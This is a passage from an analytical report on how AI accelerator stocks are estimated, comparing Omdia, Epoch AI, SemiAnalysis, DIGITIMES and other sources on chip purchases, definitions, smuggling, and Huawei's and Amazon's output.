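| Microsoft | 485,000 | 96,000 | 200,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | – | – |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | – | – |
| Meta | 224,000 | 173,000 | about 1.5 million |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 | – | – |
| Amazon | 196,000 | – | 1.3 million |
| Google | 169,000 | – | about 1.5 million |
| Oracle | 125,000 | – | – |

The public explanation of Omdia's method is one sentence in the Financial Times article, which Today in the Markets reposted. It lists companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipments and "supply chain intelligence" as the basis for the estimates, but doesn't give the weight of each source or the number of Microsoft's 485,000 chips that Omdia traced through server makers rather than inferred from spending. Nvidia and Microsoft didn't clarify this either. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, reported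 that Nvidia declined to comment and that a Microsoft spokesperson talked about partnerships with chipmakers.

The list omits some large buyers. The trade site Data Center Dynamics (DCD) noted that Apple was missing, and press accounts of the list don't mention CoreWeave. By its own count, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs in 2024, which would put it level with Amazon. The eight rows above add up to about 1.86 million chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 2.7 million Hoppers that year. Part of the gap may be due to timing. Omdia's own total for Nvidia was well below Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI suggests that Omdia's total may have covered only part of the year.

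The rows aren't fully comparable either. Microsoft's chips were H100s and H200s, whereas ByteDance and Tencent ordered the H800 and H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. The H20 has much less computing power than the H100, so 230,000 chips in China could amount to far fewer H100-equivalents than Meta's 224,000. The Financial Times wrote that the two Chinese companies had "ordered" their chips, while Amazon and Google "bought" theirs, and chips ordered in 2024 may have arrived later. The Microsoft figure also includes an unknown number of chips that the company runs for OpenAI.

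The list spread anyway. Omdia gave figures directly to GRIP, a compliance news site, which published them in *Microsoft has purchased half a million advanced Nvidia chips*. TrendForce, an Omdia competitor, also carried the Microsoft figure on its news service. *Microsoft Leads in purchasing 500K NVIDIA Hopper AI Chip in 2024* (2024) took the figure from a Taiwanese newspaper, which had taken it from the Financial Times, and rounded it up.

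Epoch AI's reuse of Omdia's figures has had more lasting effects. Because it doubted Omdia's total, it kept only the proportions between the American buyers. It scaled these so that the five hyperscalers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, with Microsoft at 18%, and then combined the results with Bloomberg's. For Oracle in 2024, Omdia was the only source. Epoch AI also used Omdia's figures for AMD, which showed Meta taking about half of all MI300X chips and Microsoft 30%. It doubted these shares too and treated them as high-end estimates. It still carried them forward to 2025, with a range of 30% to 60% for Meta, so public estimates of who owned AMD's chips that year depend partly on a list made before the end of 2024.

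### From yearly purchases to an installed base

Omdia's list covers purchases in a single year, while an installed base builds up over many:

**installed base = the sum, over all past years, of (chips shipped that year × share of those chips in service now)**

The share of chips in service depends mostly on how long owners keep them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country receives 100,000 accelerators in 2021 and deliveries double each year, reaching 3.2 million in 2026. Every chip starts work in the year it arrives, and owners keep each one for either exactly three years or exactly six, counting the year of delivery. The table also shows what happens if deliveries are flat, and if they double until 2026 and then stop.

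| Invented case | Installed base, three-year life | Installed base, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries double every year, end of 2026 | 5.6 million | 6.3 million |
| Deliveries flat at 1 million a year, end of 2026 | 3 million | 6 million |
| Deliveries double until 2026, then stop, end of 2029 | 0 | 5.6 million |

While deliveries are doubling, the assumed lifetime makes little difference because most chips are new. The six-year assumption gives a total 12.5% higher than the shorter one. With flat deliveries, it gives twice as many chips. Three years after deliveries stop, the country still has working accelerators under the six-year assumption but none under the shorter one. An agreement that limited chip production would move the world from doubling deliveries towards flat or stopped ones. Chip lifetime, which analysts can treat as a detail today, would then become one of the main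 sources of error.

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips stay in use. Owners tend to replace a chip when a newer one would make better use of the same electricity and floor space, so the decision depends on demand as well as wear. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 oldest GPUs during 2023, but it assumed no retirements for 2026 because customers still wanted older chips. Owners would presumably keep old chips longer if power became cheap or new chips became scarce, and limits on production would make new chips scarce.

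### Chips waiting for power

Some of the newest chips are not running yet, which causes a different error. In the doubling example, a one-quarter delay between delivery and use would leave 800,000 of the 2026 chips idle at the end of the year, more than the 700,000-chip difference between the estimates for the two lifetimes.

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often a server maker, so assembly, shipping and installation come afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is first used between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it. At the end of 2025, Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory that it had not yet sold or delivered.

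Counting chips from sales overstates how many are running. Counting from working data centers, as Epoch AI does for xAI, understates how many are owned, because the owner may have received chips it has not yet switched on.

It is hard to establish how many chips are waiting to be installed, and for how long. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI reasoned that a company storing a full quarter's chips would have billions of dollars earning nothing. It therefore shortened its assumed delay from one quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave's managers reported installing more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to a site, which supports the shorter delay.

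Epoch AI appears to have made an error in counting the chips that CoreWeave owns but isn't yet running. The text gives 79,000, but the totals of about 520,000 owned and 497,000 running imply only 23,000. The 79,000 figure is close to the number of chips CoreWeave would need for its entire expansion in the following quarter, but Epoch AI meant to include only about 40% of them. The same error would be much harder to detect in a paid model.

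Reasoning from cost also assumes that buildings and electricity will be ready roughly when the owner expects. In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said the company was short of power rather than chips, and the problem has since spread. *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (Yu, 2026) reported that the industry was worried less about whether enough electricity existed than about whether it would arrive on time. In October 2026, the chairman of Delta Electronics, which makes power equipment, told investors that shortages of electricity and trained technicians in the US were making delivery schedules harder to predict (Tu, 2026, *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC*). A few days later, DIGITIMES's *AI投資疑慮突升、晶片需求反更火 供應鏈擴產腳步不停歇* (2026) also listed construction delays and trouble getting permits.

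The result is the large stock of unfinished work at North American sites that DIGITIMES reported on 30 November. Its public summary doesn't give the number of chips involved, and "work in progress" could mean servers in crates, racks without power or half-finished halls. Still, the report is a reason to doubt that a five-week delay, plausible for one well-run company in 2025, holds for the whole industry in 2026. A treaty body would also have to decide whether idle chips count. They do no computing, but their owner could start using them as soon as power arrives.

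### Rented, relocated and smuggled chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the accelerators they use. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Nearly all of these chips belonged to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies, so a table of chip owners would show very few under OpenAI.

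To estimate Anthropic's computing capacity, Epoch AI had to start from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, had written for its own investors. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or bias in the memo could explain the difference, so Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate.

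A single site can involve several companies. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them. All four companies are American, so a count by country would be the same whichever one the analyst chose. The choice matters when Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. The same chip then counts towards the US by owner, China by user and the third country by location. The US government has since moved to tighten the rules on such rentals, according to DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026).

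Resale and smuggling make it uncertain who owns a chip, because Nvidia's accounts record the first sale but not what the buyer does next. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. This hardly affects the world total, since Nvidia has already counted the chips as sold, and even the high estimate is only about 12% of the more than 13 million H100-equivalents it had sold by the end of 2025. But it greatly changes the total for China, whose official Nvidia purchases since 2022 Epoch AI puts at 400,000 H100-equivalents in its central estimate. Adding the smuggled chips would raise that to between 700,000 and 2 million.

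For that range, Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia correctly identified its sales to CoreWeave, xAI and the hyperscalers, and that the smuggled chips came from sales to other customers. The known cases fit this assumption. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. That allegation depends on comparing orders with the chips actually in the data centers, which shipment data cannot show.

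### DeepSeek's chips

Errors that partly cancel in a world total can dominate the estimate for a single company. The most disputed case is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025. That month, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. The company shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, and kept them in more than one place.

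Patel and colleagues were more confident in some of their numbers than in others. They were "confident" that spending on GPUs had passed $500 million, but said only that they "believe" the figure of 50,000 chips. Their estimate for servers was about $1.6 billion. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's paid accelerator model for more detail.

Others soon changed the claim. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested that he had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. In April 2025 the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party said DeepSeek had reportedly developed its model using over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which it might have obtained by evading export controls. Claims Journal (2025) reported that this figure came from SemiAnalysis. It probably combines the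 50,000 Hoppers with 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021.

The committee's wording made the estimate sound more damaging than it was. Having access to 60,000 chips is different from using them all to develop one model. High-Flyer had also bought its A100s before the export controls existed, and Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with them. In SemiAnalysis's breakdown, only the 10,000 or so H100s point clearly to evasion.

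Nvidia disputes that DeepSeek has H100s. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them and was using workarounds to get them, as NDTV reported. Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, according to Asia Times. Neither gave a number. The official had access to intelligence but was making a case against DeepSeek. Nvidia had sales records but also had an interest in showing that its chips had not been diverted.

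DeepSeek has published chip counts only for particular training runs. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and later reported training R1 from that base on 512 H800s for 80 hours. In September 2025 it acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, CTV News reported. This fits one part of SemiAnalysis's account, but the training figures don't show how many chips DeepSeek owns, because AI companies normally own many more than they use in one run.

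The committee had meanwhile asked Nvidia for its records. Its January letter to the Commerce Department (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes them as showing that V3 needed 2.788 million hours of H800 time, a number DeepSeek had already published. Divided among 2,048 chips, that comes to about 57 days, a plausible length for a training run, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek owned 5,000 chips or 60,000. A year after the original estimate, the committee had documents from the manufacturer but cited no count of its own.

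In February 2026 a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, newer chips that SemiAnalysis's estimate of Hoppers had not covered. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the US government expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces that might reveal which chips it had used.

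## Differences of definition behind conflicting totals

Two analysts who agree on how many chips exist can still publish different totals. One may count chips and the other servers, or one may leave out cheap chips that the other includes. Simple arithmetic can reconcile some of these differences, but others hide real disagreement about how many chips exist. Readers can't tell from the headline totals alone which kind of difference they are seeing.

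### Six million GPUs or three million

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Most analysts would have counted 3 million Blackwells, but Huang counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU. Epoch AI found this definition, "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", in the small print of his slide. A Hopper package has only one large die, so the Hopper and Blackwell totals are in different units.

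Adding Huang's two figures gives 10 million GPUs, though Nvidia had shipped 7 million packages. Published performance ratings usually describe a whole package, so multiplying them by 6 million would also double the estimate of Blackwell's total computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.5 million Blackwells is less than half of 6 million, but only about 15% below 3 million.

Blackwell hardware is easy to miscount at several levels. Nvidia mostly sells it in the NVL72, a rack of 72 packages. Each "superchip" in the rack joins two packages to one ordinary processor. The rack therefore contains 144 dies, 72 packages or 36 superchips, and a careless writer could call any of these "chips". Converting between dies and packages is easy because the number of dies per package is fixed and public, but a reader has to notice that it's needed. An agreement that capped "GPUs" at 100,000 without defining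 the word could allow either 100,000 Blackwell packages or 50,000, depending on whether the word meant packages or dies.

### Current totals and their units

Current forecasts use at least three units. DIGITIMES publishes separate forecasts for chips and servers. Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026) reported DIGITIMES's October server forecast, which defines a high-end AI server as one that uses HBM. Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026) reported a rival server forecast from MIC, a Taiwanese research institute.

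Yicai's *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026) reported Omdia's prediction that AI ASIC shipments will exceed GPU shipments in 2028. According to Sina's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026), the prediction comes from the latest edition of Omdia's data center processor forecast. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) covers only custom chips, while TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) measures the market for AI processors and accelerator cards in dollars.

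| Source | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, October 2026 | High-end cloud accelerators | about 15.8 million | 25.951 million | – |
| Omdia, in Yicai, August 2026 | GPUs and custom chips | – | – | 20.6 million |
| Counterpoint Research, January 2026 | Custom chips only | – | 3 times the 2024 total | over 15 million |
| DIGITIMES, in Newtalk, October 2026 | AI servers | over 2.5 million, of which 2.37 million high-end | – | – |
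| DIGITIMES, November 2026 | AI servers | – | 4.65 million | – |
| MIC, in Lee, September 2026 | AI servers | about 4.6 million | 5.4 million | – |
| TrendForce, in Evertiq, August 2026 | AI servers, growth only | up nearly 31% | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2026 | Spending on accelerators | $392 billion | – | $758 billion |
| TechInsights, January 2026 | Sales of AI processors and cards | – | – | over $500 billion |

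The 2026 figures for DIGITIMES (chips) and MIC (servers) are calculated from each firm's 2027 forecast and growth rate. IDC counts accelerator cards instead, though its best-known recent figure covers only China.

### From chips to servers

DIGITIMES's forecasts for 2026 imply about 6.7 accelerators per high-end server. That average is a poor guide to any one company, because the number of chips per server varies.

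In 2027 the choice of unit even changes who comes first. Counting chips, DIGITIMES puts Nvidia ahead with 9.096 million to Google's 8.009 million. Counting servers, DIGITIMES expects those with Google's TPUs to exceed 40% of the total and overtake Nvidia's. Both can be true. Forty percent of 4.65 million is 1.86 million servers, so each would hold at most 4.3 TPUs on average. Nvidia ships more chips in fewer servers, so its servers must hold more. (In dollars Nvidia would be further ahead, since Epoch AI's price for a Blackwell is about three times its price for a TPU v7.)

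Racks cause a similar problem, because an analyst could count an NVL72 as one server or count its parts separately. DIGITIMES's figures suggest that it counts the parts. Its chip forecast implies about 7.7 million Nvidia accelerators in 2026, and Newtalk reported that more than half of the 2.37 million high-end servers would use them. That is an average of fewer than 6.5 chips per server, which would be impossible if most of the chips were in racks of 72 and each rack counted once. So DIGITIMES probably counts one NVL72 as eleven or more servers, while a firm that counted racks would count it as one. Converting server counts into chip counts requires knowing the mix of server types, which the firms mostly share only with paying customers.

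### What makes a server an AI server?

MIC forecasts about 4.6 million AI servers in 2026, while DIGITIMES forecasts just over 2.5 million. Their totals for servers of all kinds are much closer. MIC's forecast implies 16.5 million. DIGITIMES says its 2.37 million high-end servers will be just over 15% of all servers, which implies a total slightly under 15.8 million. The two firms seem to be covering much the same market, but MIC classes 28% of it as AI servers and DIGITIMES about 16%.

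A broader definition at MIC could explain the gap in 2026, but it can't easily explain the one in 2027, when MIC's total is only 16% higher than DIGITIMES's. If MIC counts everything DIGITIMES counts plus some simpler machines, the number of simpler machines would have to fall from about 2.1 million in 2026 to 750,000 a year later, in a booming market. It's more likely that the firms also disagree about growth, or that DIGITIMES had raised its expectations by the time it published, almost three months after MIC.

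TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by nearly 31% in 2026, while DIGITIMES expects shipments of high-end AI servers to rise by 56%. A difference in scope could explain the whole gap. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that high-end servers grew from about 1.52 million to 2.37 million. If TrendForce agreed, but also counted 1.2 million simpler servers whose number stayed the same, its total would rise from about 2.7 million to 3.6 million, or 31%. TrendForce could just as well use a narrow definition and expect fewer high-end servers than DIGITIMES does. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from a growth rate published without a total or a definition.

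Chip counts also depend on which chips are included. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, and accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups. It thinks these other designers' chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. They could make up a larger share of the number of chips, because each of Meta's older accelerators has a small fraction of an H100's power. Small chips can badly distort a count. Epoch AI estimates that more than a third of the units the Chinese designer Cambricon sold in 2024 were chips for small devices, which brought in about 0.5% of its revenue.

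### When custom chips overtake GPUs

Analysts also disagree about when custom chips will outsell GPUs. In its late 2024 *Narrative* on data center processors, TechInsights expected custom chips to catch up by 2026. DIGITIMES now says 2027, while Omdia and Counterpoint Research say 2028.

DIGITIMES and Omdia disagree mostly about custom chips. DIGITIMES forecasts 10.7 million GPUs for 2027, close to the 10.1 million Omdia forecasts for 2028. But it forecasts 15.3 million custom chips for 2027, against Omdia's 10.5 million for 2028. DIGITIMES has the larger total even though it counts only high-end accelerators, which should make its total smaller.

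Omdia may have narrowed its own definition since 2024. The custom chips in its list of 2024 buyers total about 4.5 million, a third of them Meta's. Reaching its newer forecast of 10.5 million would take average growth of only 24% a year, while DIGITIMES expects custom chip shipments to more than double in 2027 alone. If the newer forecast excludes Meta's early chips, the real growth rate is higher. Checking this would require Omdia's definitions.

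Forecasts that give the same market shares can still differ on totals. Counterpoint Research gives Google 52% of custom chips in 2027, and DIGITIMES's figures also work out to 52%. But Counterpoint Research expects the market to pass 15 million chips only in 2028, a year later than DIGITIMES does.

### Dollar totals

Totals in dollars don't depend on whether the analyst counts dies or servers, but they do depend on which products the analyst includes. TechInsights valued the data center processor market at $136.3 billion in 2024, while Omdia put GPUs and AI accelerators at $123 billion. The TechInsights total is higher because it includes ordinary processors (CPUs) and reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. Without them, its figure for GPUs and custom chips is about $110 billion, which is lower than Omdia's.

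The remaining gap may come from what counts as part of the chip. The share TechInsights assigns to GPUs is worth about $90 billion. Nvidia alone reported $102.3 billion in computing revenue for its fiscal year ending in January 2025, but that includes server parts, software and cloud services. An analyst who values only processors and cards will get a lower total than one who starts from Nvidia's accounts.

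Forecasts differ much more for 2030 than for 2025. For 2025, TechInsights expected $220 billion, close to Omdia's $207 billion. For 2030, it expected more than $800 billion, while Omdia had forecast $286 billion five months earlier. TechInsights's figure includes CPUs for AI, but these would have to bring in over $500 billion to explain the difference, and all data center CPUs brought in about $23 billion in 2024. The gap therefore comes mainly from different expectations of market growth.

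### Which year?

A label such as "2025" can also mean different periods. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025 and Broadcom's ended about nine months later, in November, so the two years overlap by only about three months. If both companies shipped chips at the same rate, and that rate doubled every year, Broadcom's fiscal 2025 total would be 68% higher than Nvidia's. Epoch AI corrects for this by spreading each company's quarterly figures over calendar quarters. Both companies publish quarterly revenue, but an analyst's annual total can't be adjusted this way because it has no quarterly breakdown.

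Estimators also differ on when to count a chip. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips and 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. It based the forecast on packaging capacity, so some of those chips would have reached Amazon only in 2026. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its 2025 count and accepted that its total might be too low.

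Firms also revise their forecasts for a given year. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) announced a significant revision to its 2026 volumes, mainly because of Google's TPUs. Evertiq reported that TrendForce had raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 28%. Two firms' figures for 2026 may therefore differ only because they were published at different times.

Whether an outsider can convert one total into another depends on what the firms publish alongside it:

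| Conversion | What it requires | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Dies to packages | Dies per package | Public |
| Fiscal to calendar year | Quarterly figures | Public for company revenue |
| All processors to accelerators | Breakdown by type | Sometimes in a free summary |
| Servers to chips | Mix of server types | Mostly in paid reports |
| One firm's "AI servers" to another's | Both definitions, with volumes for each type | Seldom public |
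| Packaging date to delivery date | Delay for each chip | Analysts' assumptions |

No conversion turns an old forecast into a new one, or either into an outcome.

### Amazon's chips in 2024

Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. (Inferentia is an older family, designed for running models rather than training them.) Epoch AI reads SemiAnalysis's charts as implying about 500,000. No conversion that outsiders can try reconciles the two figures.

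Since SemiAnalysis's chart has no numbers, Epoch AI measured its bars. Production of Trainium2, the newest chip at the time, was about four times as high in 2025 as in 2024, so 2024 accounted for a fifth of the two-year Trainium2 total. Production of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 equalled about 14% of that total. Epoch AI then applied these proportions to Amazon's later statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which gave roughly 300,000 Trainium2 chips and 200,000 older ones in 2024.

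Even if every chip had two dies and Omdia had counted each die, 500,000 chips would become a million, still 300,000 short of Omdia's total. Timing also explains little of the gap. The chart shows when TSMC packaged the chips, while Omdia counted deployment, which comes later. Counting by deployment would move some Trainium2 chips made in late 2024 into 2025, widening the gap. It would also move some older chips from 2023 into 2024, but the chart shows Trainium1 production peaking in mid-2024, so a short delay would add tens of thousands of chips rather than 800,000.

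The chart's scale can be the problem only if the number Amazon reported is badly wrong. The chart's proportions would give 1.3 million chips in 2024 only if Amazon had about 3.8 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, almost three times what it reported.

The remaining explanation is the mix of older and newer chips. Trainium2 launched only in late 2024, so Omdia probably wasn't counting a million of them that year. Epoch AI infers that Omdia's total must include about a million older chips, five times as many as the chart suggests, but adds that Omdia may have assumed far more Trainium2 chips than others did.

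Counterpoint Research's figures support Omdia's estimate. The firm expects the ten largest hyperscalers to deploy more than 40 million custom chips between 2024 and 2028. If about 15 million of those come in 2028, about 25 million remain for 2024 to 2027. Counterpoint also says that shipments triple from 2024 to 2027. If shipments never fall from one year to the next, the 2024 total must be between 2.5 million and 4.2 million. Amazon's share that year was 36%, or between 0.9 million and 1.5 million chips. This is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and Counterpoint may share sources with Omdia, but even the low end is well above 500,000.

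Epoch AI gives a range of 200,000 to one million for the older chips instead of choosing between the estimates, which puts Amazon's total for 2024 between 500,000 and 1.3 million. The range is proportionally narrower in H100-equivalents, because a Trainium2 is worth about two thirds of an H100 and the older chips have only around 30% of a Trainium2's power. Amazon's chips for 2024 then come to between 240,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The high end is 1.7 times the low end, compared with 2.6 times for the chip count. Omdia could narrow the range further by publishing how many of its 1.3 million chips were Trainium2, and SemiAnalysis could do so by putting numbers on its chart.

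## China, where the estimates diverge most

The highest estimate for Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2025 was four times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times for Amazon's chips in 2024. The lowest Huawei estimate came from the US government. The number of Nvidia chips that reached China in 2025 is about as uncertain, and it matters more for the country's total computing power.

### Huawei's output in 2025

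On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that, by the department's estimate, Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", which turned the upper limit into a forecast.

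The other estimates are higher, though they don't all cover the same thing:

| Source | Date | What it covers | Chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Production capacity | at or below 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | Ascend 910C only | about 300,000 |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | no date given | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | All Ascends, partly a forecast | 805,000 |
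| IDC | April 2026 | Ascends shipped in China | about 812,000 |

The 910C has two processor dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, twice as much of each as the older 910B, so the mix of the two chips matters as well as the total. SemiAnalysis's total includes 653,000 of the 910C, while Bernstein splits its total evenly between the two. SemiAnalysis's total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips and, by Epoch AI's conversion rates, about 42% higher in computing power.

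Epoch AI puts the total at about 800,000, but this doesn't independently support SemiAnalysis's estimate, because Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs as the more detailed. IDC's figure may provide independent support. It came out after the year ended and is within 1% of a forecast SemiAnalysis made in September. But IDC's sources aren't public, and the two firms may have shared some.

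Huawei's revenue provides another check. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by the news aggregator Ben's Bites. If Huawei sold 812,000 chips, that is about $9,200 per chip. This price is believable because Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950PR, costs 50,000 to 70,000 yuan (roughly $7,200 to $10,100), according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). If Huawei sold 200,000, the same revenue would be $37,500 per chip, about the price of an Nvidia Blackwell, for a chip weaker than an H100. So unless most of the revenue came from something other than chips, Huawei sold far more than 200,000.

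Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. This would explain much of the difference, because Huawei had relied on imported processor dies and memory until recently. But a count that strict would be close to zero, because Chinese companies made hardly any HBM in 2025. The department may instead have counted chips with Chinese dies and foreign memory. Kessler mentions neither limit in the quoted statement.

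### How SemiAnalysis got to 805,000

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 8 September 2025) sets out SemiAnalysis's reasoning and rejects the 200,000 figure. It uses the supply-side method.

TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through a shell company. To build the number of Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025, Huawei would have needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. It could therefore have built all of those chips without using any dies made in China. This makes a low official figure for chips with Chinese-made dies more plausible, at least if the figure counts chips that Huawei finished rather than dies that it could have ordered.

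Huawei's Chinese foundry, SMIC, was meanwhile expanding. Patel and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2025 it could process 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They argued that a few percent of this capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies, and the arithmetic supports this. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. Five percent of SMIC's capacity at the end-of-2025 rate is 27,000 wafers a year, enough for about 2.2 million dies. If half of them worked, Huawei could make about 540,000 910Cs, which use two dies each.

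Other figures in the article are less reliable. It says that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of dies a month, but that many wafers have room for only about 1.6 million, before defects. It probably means millions a year. The article also forecasts that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, yet says that with unlimited memory Huawei's output would have been 1.175 million chips.

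Patel and colleagues considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the scarcest input. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Patel and colleagues put Samsung's total direct shipments at 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers and routes brought China's supply to 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips if none were wasted.

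The 805,000 Ascend chips of 2025 needed only 5.8 million memory stacks, yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of that year. Earlier Ascends had used some of it, other Chinese chip designers had probably used some too, and more was lost in failed packages. Epoch AI later assumed that Huawei got 80% of the memory and that 80% of its packages worked. The table applies these assumptions to both firms' production figures.

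| | SemiAnalysis's production, 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI's production, late 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks available to Huawei | 10.4 million | 10.4 million |
| 910Bs built (four stacks each) | about 602,000 | 300,000 |
| 910Cs built (eight stacks each) | about 703,000 | 610,000 |
| Stacks used, including waste | 10.0 million | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left for 2026 | 0.4 million | 2.8 million |
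| 910Cs Huawei could still build | about 36,000 | 280,000 |

The production SemiAnalysis estimates would have used up almost all the memory, which fits its claim that Huawei was running out. Epoch AI leaves out most of 2024, so it finds enough memory left for another 280,000 chips. The two can agree almost exactly on Huawei's output in 2025 and still disagree about 2026, because output in 2026 also depends on how much memory went into chips in 2024.

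### The forecast for 2026

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's main memory maker, CXMT, was only starting to produce HBM, and they expected it to make about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. With unlimited memory, they thought, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

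Huawei's output seems to have risen instead. IDC's latest count has Huawei shipping 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That is about twice SemiAnalysis's forecast for the whole year. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, double the year before, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. The Japan Times carried that story. (Since a 910C takes two dies, 1.2 million of them would go into 910Cs.)

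These numbers are not a fair test of the forecast, because Huawei changed both the chip and its memory. In March 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that year, with full-scale shipments starting in the second half. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably doesn't use HBM. The chip's memory has half the bandwidth of the 910C's, and in a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT already made plenty of ordinary low-power memory, so Huawei could build this chip without HBM, which SemiAnalysis had identified as scarce.

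Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. Most of them do not depend on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
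| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to what SemiAnalysis predicted Huawei would make without foreign memory. But the 950DT version in Epoch AI's model has 96 gigabytes, so these chips use about 28% less memory in total than 250,000 910Cs would. Epoch AI also took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

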